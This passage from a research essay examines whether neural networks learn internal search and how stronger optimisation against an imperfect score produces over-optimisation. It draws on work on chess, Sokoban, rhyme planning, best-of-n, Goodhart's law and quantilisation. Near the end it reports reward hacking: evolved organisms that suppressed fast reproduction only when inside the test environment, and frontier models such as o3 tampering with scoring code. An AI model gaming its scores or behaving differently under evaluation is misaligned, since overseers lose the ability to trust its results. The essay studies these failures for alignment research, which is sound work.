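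This objection is strongest if searching means generating complete candidates and testing them one by one. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) replies that efficient searches seldom work that way. A person planning a trip to the shops when time is short first finds a gap in their calendar, then chooses a shop near where they will be, and then adjusts the plan so that the frozen food doesn't melt. They don't imagine hundreds of complete trips. At each stage they ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that results, and use the answer to narrow down the harder one.

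Computers can use the same trick. If a program ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and the length of that line helps it choose which real paths to explore first. johnswentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its function, as a process that takes any problem from a wide class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a process can call itself to solve parts of a problem, which is a reason training might favour one that works for many goals. If developers found this kind of search inside a network, they could perhaps give it a different goal, which might make AI easier to control.

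Ivan Vendrov had argued that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, Vendrov accepted that methods for generating shortcuts made inner search much more likely, particularly in recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly. But Vendrov still rejected the argument from compactness, pointing out that developers could shrink models like GPT-3 only about twofold before performance fell sharply. Another commenter replied that removing half the weights would already be a large saving.

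The two sides also used different definitions. A third commenter noted that johnswentworth's definition could include the standard formula for fitting a line, which gives the answer without comparing alternatives. To show evidence of an inner search in the narrower sense, researchers need to find a network that represents possible future actions, compares them, and acts on the result.

### Looking ahead in chess

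Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that processes each position in a single pass, and on its own it is rated over 2600 on the website Lichess.

Researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then delivers checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about the rook's move should influence its choice of the knight's move.

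Jenner and colleagues tested this with a technique called activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board where a different move was best, then copied the activations for one square from the second run into the first. Patching the square where the third move would land had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

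They also found a connection, one of about 1.5 million, that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than 10% of puzzles, removing it alone had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple classifier for reading particular information from a network's activations. It identified the third move 92% of the time, but only 15% when applied to an untrained copy of the network.

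This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a future move. But a search compares different lines of play rather than following just one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested it on 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting the square for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if it were comparing the two lines.

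Cruz also found traces of information about the seventh move, though the probe's accuracy was low. The mechanisms varied with the geometry of the position. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Cruz concedes that the results could reflect sophisticated pattern matching. The network seems to do something between searching and recalling stored patterns. Leela's developers had trained it to reproduce the choices of a tree search, which may have encouraged look-ahead more than most training does.

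### Solutions that the network doesn't play

Finding a look-ahead mechanism isn't enough to predict the network's move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output step to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the network played a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

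The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these positions. A probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. The later layers seemed to override the solution because they favoured cautious play. The correct line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though it also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

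The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97% of the failures, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network played, so the network was not choosing the move that led to the position it rated highest. The training score does not explain the failures either, because Sandmann and colleagues calculated that it would have put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move. They think the network learned a preference for cautious moves that suited most of its training games, and that this preference carried over to positions where caution was a mistake.

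### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of an inner search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so a player who doesn't plan can easily make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned to play on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. Its developers had not given it a planning procedure or a separate model of how the game works.

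For each square, probes could read whether the agent would later step onto it, whether it would push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the readings usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. Early in a level, several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

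To test whether these plans affected the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the activation patterns that the probes had learned, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels, compared with 27.8% when they added random patterns of similar size. For routes along which the agent would push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

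The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level. After the pause, the probes' readings predicted the agent's later actions more accurately. Extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage of training when the probes became able to read its plans. Standing still should not help an agent that only looks up stored responses.

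In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network sometimes gives itself this extra time by pacing in circles at the start of a level, and that training encourages this. The researchers could predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan.

Some of the same researchers later worked out part of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Particular groups of activations store the planned moves, and small sets of weights extend each route one square at a time, matching how each action moves the player. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets an alternative develop. This is a form of backtracking, a standard technique in hand-written search programs.

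It is reasonable to call this a search, since the agent builds several possible routes, drops bad ones and acts on what is left. The process is closer to johnswentworth's picture of search than to his critics', because the agent doesn't generate complete plans and score them one by one. But the agent solves only one kind of puzzle, in a game researchers chose because it requires planning. Bush and colleagues found some signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they say it is still unknown whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

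### Rhymes chosen in advance

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku did something like planning ahead when it wrote rhyming poetry. At the line break after the first line, its activations already contained information about words that could end the second line, and this information influenced what it wrote.

*What's the plan?* (2026) describes a simple way to change such a plan. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's activations in two conditions, such as before lines that need one rhyme and before lines that need another. Adding this difference at the end of the first line changed both the rhyming word the model later produced and the words leading up to it. The effect on the earlier words is the more important evidence of planning, because they would not be expected to change if the model picked its rhyme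 only on reaching the last word.

Planning of this kind seems to increase with scale. *What's the plan?* found that measures of planning rose with model size and were higher in models trained to follow instructions. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, a family of open models, and argue that it emerges with scale.

However, a plan that can be read from a model may not affect its output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) compares what probes can read from a model with what changes its output when researchers patch it. Models could contain clear information about a coming rhyme but have no single place where changing that information changed the rhyme. Whether a model had such a place depended on its size and architecture. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reproduced Anthropic's finding in open models, but only by tracing more specific features and connections.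 Methods that act on a model's overall activations failed to change its plans, although they worked for factual recall. This is hard to reconcile with the success of simple steering in *What's the plan?*, and the difference may come from the models or from what each team counted as success.

These results are evidence of planning but only weak evidence of search. A model could get a suitable word from a stored association between sounds, then write towards it, without comparing possible lines. The plan also covers only a few words, so we can't infer that the model plans an hour's work in the same way.

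### When the search is in the text

A chain of thought weakens the objection that search takes too much computation for a network. Without one, a transformer has to finish its look-ahead within its layers. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which a transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead while exploring a graph, a set of connected points. That is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten. The paper also proves that gradient descent can find this construction if the training data contain suitable written reasoning steps.

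A model that writes down its reasoning can propose an approach, notice a mistake and go back, using the text as its memory. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, learned to correct itself in this way. Sandmann and colleagues compare such models to Leela playing with its tree search. The network suggests promising next steps in a search over possible chains of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then trains the network on the chains that succeeded, much as Leela's network learns from the results of its tree search. The network may therefore learn to produce steps quickly that once required a written search.

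A reasoning model may therefore still search even if inspection finds no search within a single pass, because a network that only supplies good next steps can carry out a search across thousands of steps. People can easily inspect some of this search by reading which options the model considered and why it rejected them. But some of it may not appear in the text. In the rhyme experiments, the model had settled on a rhyme before writing any of the line, and a reader would have seen no sign of it.

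### Plans and goals

People worry about inner search mainly because a network might rank its plans by a score nobody chose. Experiments on planning mostly don't test whether networks do this. When Bush and colleagues changed the Sokoban agent's plan, it still pushed the boxes onto the targets but took a longer route. They had found where the agent stores its route, but not what makes it prefer one route to another. That preference may be built into the rules for extending routes from boxes and targets rather than stored in one place, in which case developers would have no separate goal to replace.

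The chess results count somewhat against Hubinger and colleagues' assumption that search makes behaviour coherent. Leela's network looks ahead, but its choice of move also depends on a learned bias toward caution that can outweigh a forced win. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead and was trained to win would have predicted the wrong move in thousands of puzzles.

A network can also behave as if it had a consistent goal even when nobody has found a search inside it. A simple habit of moving right and avoiding obstacles would explain what the CoinRun agent did. To show that a planning network has a stable goal, researchers would have to separate the things that always went together in its training, as Langosco and colleagues did for the CoinRun agent, and see which of them its plans still lead to.

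## What stronger selection does to an imperfect score

When several solutions score equally well, inductive bias determines which one a search returns. A different problem arises when the score is slightly wrong. A harder search finds candidates with higher scores, but part of the increase comes from errors in the score, and beyond some point the candidates may get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

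### Picking the best of n

Suppose a model writes n answers to a question and a developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. The answers' true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is the true value plus an independent random error that follows the same bell curve.

The best of 16 answers has an average score of 2.50, made up of 1.25 of true value and 1.25 of error. The best of 1,024 has an average score of 4.59, again half true value and half error. The error's share stays the same as n grows, because it depends only on how much each part varies:

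error's share of the winner's score = variance of error ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 2, their share is four fifths, so the highest-scoring of 1,024 candidates scores 7.26 but has a true value of only 1.45. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

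With errors like these, harder selection always helps, though quality rises by less than the score does. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the score is correct for 999 answers in 1,000, but a fault gives the other one a score of 100 regardless of its quality.

| Answers sampled | Chance that at least one triggers the fault | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.74 |
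| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,024 | 64% | 1.17 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

As selection gets stronger, the winning answer improves at first, then gets worse until it is no better than a random one. The scorer is the same in every row. A developer who checked the scorer on 300 random answers would miss its fault 74% of the time.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen:

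- **Regressional:** the proxy is only partly correlated with the goal. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to play better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
- **Extremal:** the relationship changes at extreme values. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a scorer trained on answers where longer was always better. It may go on to favour answers far longer than anyone wants.
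- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- **Adversarial:** someone manipulates the proxy for their own purposes. A commenter on the blog post *when to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers who are paid by their students' test scores and teach to the test.

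The errors in the first best-of-n example are regressional. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind to deal with, since one can discount high scores by the expected share of error. This gives a realistic estimate of how good the winner is, but applying the same discount to every candidate doesn't change which one wins. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the proxy may work perfectly on every ordinary case.

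### How far selection moves the outputs

To compare searches of different strengths, researchers usually measure how much each one changes the distribution of outputs. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the sum, over all outputs x, of P(x) × ln[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

Q(x) is the probability of output x before selection, and P(x) is its probability afterwards. The result is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and is zero if selection doesn't change the probabilities.

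For best-of-n sampling, let u be the fraction of possible answers, weighted by probability, that score no higher than the winner. All n samples fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability of answers at that level by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this multiplier over the winning answers. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives:

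KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

This is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,024. The second figure is about 8.6 bits, slightly less than the 10 bits of optimisation power of the same selection.

Many papers treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper limit. If a model has only two equally likely answers, always picking the better one moves the distribution by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so no value of n can move it further. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long text.

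### The first measured curves

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of over-optimisation. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements of 90,000 pairs of answers. These smaller models supplied the proxy scores. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

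The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the results well:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The number α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak is at d = 2.5, where d² is 6.25 nats. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples and raises the gold score by 1.25. Halving β doubles that gain to 2.5, but moves the peak to 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples.

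Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold score for a given size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement or damage. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare different methods, though it is useful for comparing runs of one method.

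Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures, since independent bell-curve errors could not make the gold score fall. They didn't expect adversarial failures because their models weren't capable enough, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are. Their experiment also leaves out any difference between what human judges prefer and what people really want.

### What later measurements add

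The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but had no clear rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In their simplified model, the greatest gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of K is roughly proportional to the square root of either K or ln M, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds about ln M, the data contain too little information to identify better answers, and further selection risks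 over-optimisation.

In the experiments, the peak gold score did grow very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxies they hardly distinguish √(ln M) from ln M.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the gold model with questions that have checkable answers. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. The researchers also tried penalizing unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. The table shows the peak accuracy and the accuracy with 512 answers.

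| Test | Reward model | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On two of the three tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was fairly weak, so a better one would probably do less damage, but the results confirm that the fall isn't caused by using one model to judge another.

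Reinforcement learning on an imperfect score can quickly make a model less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between the 15th and 45th training steps, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its accuracy on a larger set was 43 percentage points lower than before training. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

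Over-optimisation isn't inevitable, however. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to choose between possible actions for a simulated robot, and deliberately introduced errors into the simulator's predictions. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of candidate actions from one to 75 still raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But the errors eliminated most of the reduction in safety violations, which fell from 10.3% to 9.1% instead of the 4.5% achieved with an accurate simulator.

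Some tasks went much worse. In one that involved handing over a can of soda, completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. However, Khattar and colleagues picked out this task because the effect was strong, and they ran it only ten times at each setting. They also tested a rule that rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The action chosen under this rule was still unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75. No filter that relies only on the simulator's predictions can catch these mistakes.

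Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as n grows: the true value may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They state a theorem that it changes direction at most once. This holds if true value rises and then falls as the score increases, but not for every score. Suppose the fault in the earlier example made the score an answer's true value plus 100, instead of replacing the true value altogether. The winner's true value would rise, fall when faulty answers started to win, and rise again once there were many faulty answers to choose from. A developer who finds a peak therefore can't be sure it is the only one.

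Scores that record only a pass or a fail behave differently, because sampling more programs makes a pass more likely without making a passing program more likely to be genuine. If 1% of a model's programs solve a task and 0.1% pass the tests by a trick, about 9% of the passing programs are tricks. If the task is so hard that only one program in a million solves it, and 0.1% still pass by a trick, 99.9% of the passing programs are tricks.

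### When a penalty protects the true value

Developers who train language models on human feedback often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting model. This keeps the outputs close to those the reward model is likely to score accurately. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), training with a well-tuned penalty stayed stable, whereas a method that rewarded varied outputs instead was prone to over-optimisation. Without the penalty, a model with 2.8 billion parameters over-optimised severely at a KL divergence that models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion tolerated, so there is probably no single limit on KL divergence that is safe for every model.

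Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the protection depends on how common very large errors are. Errors are light-tailed if the chance of one exceeding a size t falls at least exponentially as t grows, as in a bell curve. They are heavy-tailed if that chance falls more slowly than any exponential, as in a power law such as 1/t³.

With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get a very high average score while hardly changing its outputs. Suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³. A model could give ordinary answers 99.9% of the time and answers with errors above 10,000 the other 0.1%, which adds at least 10 to its average score. Such answers originally had a probability of one in a trillion, so the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. Even rarer and larger errors would give the same gain with a smaller divergence.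 A KL penalty therefore allows the average score to rise without limit while the true value barely changes.

The same trick fails when the errors follow a bell curve. To add 10 to the average score through errors above 100, the model would have to produce them 10% of the time, which would require a KL divergence of about 500 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

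*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without a penalty. Goodhart's law has only a weak effect when the errors follow a bell curve. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates.

Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as the tails. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value follows a standard bell curve. The score is exact except for answers with a true value between −1 and 1, whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The chance of drawing an answer truly worth more than 10 is about one in 10²³, so a score above 10 is far more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large error. Under very strong selection, the winner will therefore almost certainly have a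 true value of 1 or less, even though the errors have light tails.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They ran a targeted search for extreme inputs to one of the models but didn't find scores high enough for the trick to work. They concluded that the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments probably came from errors that depended on the true value. Future scores could still have heavy tails, as profits from share trading do, and capping the reward would teach a trading system to ignore very large losses.

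### Sampling from the top instead of taking the best

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed a more limited kind of optimiser, the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantiliser starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

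Sampling only from the top fraction q of actions multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces the others to zero. If hidden harm is never negative, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. For example, if a person would cause a disaster one time in a million, a quantiliser that samples from the top 1% of that person's actions would cause one at most one time in 10,000. The bound holds even if the score doesn't account for the harm at all. Taylor proved that no other method with the same limit on harm can guarantee a higher expected score.

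Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound. An answer can be selected only if the model samples it, so selection can multiply its probability by at most n. The best of 100 answers therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. The bound gets weaker as n grows, which is consistent with the curves that rise and then fall.

A smaller q raises the average score but weakens the guarantee on harm. Suppose scores follow a standard bell curve and samples from the trusted distribution cause an average hidden harm of 0.1 on the same scale. Sampling from the top 20% gives an average score of 1.40 and an average harm of at most 0.5, so the average score minus harm is at least 0.90. Sampling from the top 1% gives an average score of 2.67, but the average harm could be as high as 10.

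*When to use quantilization* argues that taking the highest-scoring action may be better than quantilising if hidden harm has a fixed maximum. If actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as harms, imitating the trusted distribution is the only approach that gives any guarantee. Quantilising does best when some fairly common actions score much better than average.

Quantilisation is therefore least useful for the tasks that worried Bensinger, which are far beyond present human ability. If people would find a working plan only one time in a billion, a quantiliser needs a q of about one in a billion to find one reliably, and the bound then allows a billion times as much harm as people would be expected to cause. The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions. Five choices in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100,000 times as likely as it would be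 if people were choosing.

Khattar and colleagues tested softer selection by choosing among the robot's candidate actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. At the best settings, this raised the safe completion rate by four or five percentage points for two kinds of simulator error, but by about one point for the third. Softer selection seems to help, but it can't make up for a poor score.

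### Nonsense or cunning

Belrose and Pope's hospital planner is an example of extremal failure. A language model proposes plans, and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Belrose and Pope expect stronger selection to produce plans for constant cleaning rather than blackmail.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that the highest-scoring plans wouldn't include blackmail. They expect the classifier to have learned simple features for telling safe plans from risky ones, such as mentions of cleaning and checking, so replacing a mention of blackmail with another mention of cleaning would improve a plan's score. They argue that the classifier works less like the system's goal than like evidence that updates the language model's original distribution of plans.

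The measurements so far mostly support this prediction for learned scores. The legal model's answers came to sound more like a lawyer's, but more of them were wrong, and strong selection reduced accuracy on BBH-Hard almost to zero. Neither result looks like it came from a clever plan to raise the score.

The prediction depends partly on the fact that the classifier judges a description of the plan rather than its results. If the hospital instead scored plans by the number of lawsuits filed, constant cleaning might do badly, because untreated patients would sue. Intimidating the patients' lawyers could score well if it worked. Testing a program is closer to scoring by results. A nonsensical program fails the tests, but one that detects them and returns the expected answers can pass.

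Second, the plans come from a language model that rarely proposes blackmail. Picking the best of 1,024 plans can make blackmail at most 1,024 times as likely, so if the model proposes it once in a trillion plans, this process will almost never select it. But if developers train the model on the winning plans and repeat the process, the increases multiply. Four rounds could in principle make such a plan a trillion times as likely, if it kept winning. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks has both features that the hospital example lacks, since it scores programs by running them and repeatedly trains the model on its own successes.

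## What deployed AI systems show about search against a score

Developers now train their leading models against a score on mathematics, programming and other tasks that a machine can grade. Current systems are therefore a test of two predictions: that AI advances fastest where a machine can check the result, and that systems trained against a score learn to game it.

Karpathy set out the first prediction in a November 2025 post, which Willison (2025) quotes. An AI can practise a task if it can start again after a failed attempt, make many attempts, and have an automatic process reward each one. Searching for a proof meets all three conditions, but reorganising a hospital meets none, because nobody can put the hospital back as it was, each attempt takes years, and people disagree about how to judge the result.

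### Proofs and programs

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to a century of nonstop work by one agent. A computer checked the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a human idea narrowed the search, though the agents still had to find a proof that the checker would accept.

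FrontierMath is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems whose answers a program can check. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. Just over a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name scored 98%. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

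By October 2026 hobbyists were also using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years, 404 Media reported that month in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) points out that the task suits AI agents because a machine can compare the result with the original game. That comparison provides the score, so nobody has to write tests.

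Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of them. The speed-up coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought and which developers train with more reinforcement learning. On those three measures, reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. All three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming.

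The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no speed-up, although a program scores it too. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions, but also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. An automatic score seems to allow fast progress without guaranteeing it, since developers still have to train models on that kind of task.

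### Work that is harder to score

In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It describes the trial in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, and a model with that preference can't supply a reliable score for training.

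This trial measured how good the models were at one moment, but Karpathy's prediction is about how fast they improve. The TASTE study gives a little evidence about speed. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels on 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the newer models may not be worse than the older one, but their scores show no improvement comparable to that on FrontierMath.

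METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has evidence to the contrary. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks, such as noticing their own mistakes, may carry over to these harder-to-score tasks. Developers may also have found ways to score some of them, such as using another model's judgement.

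The size of the difference in speed is hard to estimate, because tasks that are easy to train on also tend to be tasks where progress is easy to measure. Anyone can rerun a mathematics benchmark on each new model, but Epoch's staff had to read and grade every piece of work in their trial. Developers have also targeted mathematics and programming, and that effort may explain part of the lead. The evidence supports Karpathy's claim that checkable tasks are ahead, but METR's finding counts against a stronger claim that AI will stall on everything else.

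Checkable tasks also differ in how much the check leaves out. A proof checker verifies every step, so an agent can hardly raise its score without finding a real proof, as long as the theorem is stated correctly. Software tests, by contrast, usually cover only some of what users want.

### Exploits in simulated evolution

Researchers saw searches exploit such gaps long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from people who evolved programs or simulated creatures by making random changes and keeping the variants that scored best.

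In one account of a student competition at a form of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, an evolved player made moves very far away. The opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent such a large board and crashed, so the evolved player won. In another case, a team used evolution to repair a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. The search found a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it has no numbers out of order.

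Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved not to reproduce when they received the test environment's distinctive inputs, so they passed the test and kept reproducing quickly outside it. When Ofria gave the test environment the same kind of inputs as the main one, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods at random only some of the time, so some still passed.

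Random changes and a flawed score were enough to produce these exploits, even though none of the programs had a concept of a test or any human writing to imitate. However, people contributed these stories because they were surprising, and nobody counted the uneventful runs, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often a search exploits its score. Language models also differ from these programs because they start from pretraining on human text, which contains many examples of people doing what they were asked and many of people cheating.

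### Cheating in tests of current agents

In 2025 METR began reporting similar behaviour in leading language models. Von Arx, Chan and Barnes found in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 exploited or tampered with the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of research engineering tasks, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set of mostly software tasks. They tentatively suggested that the model cheated more on the first set because it could see the scoring code there. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* adds that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many more cases.

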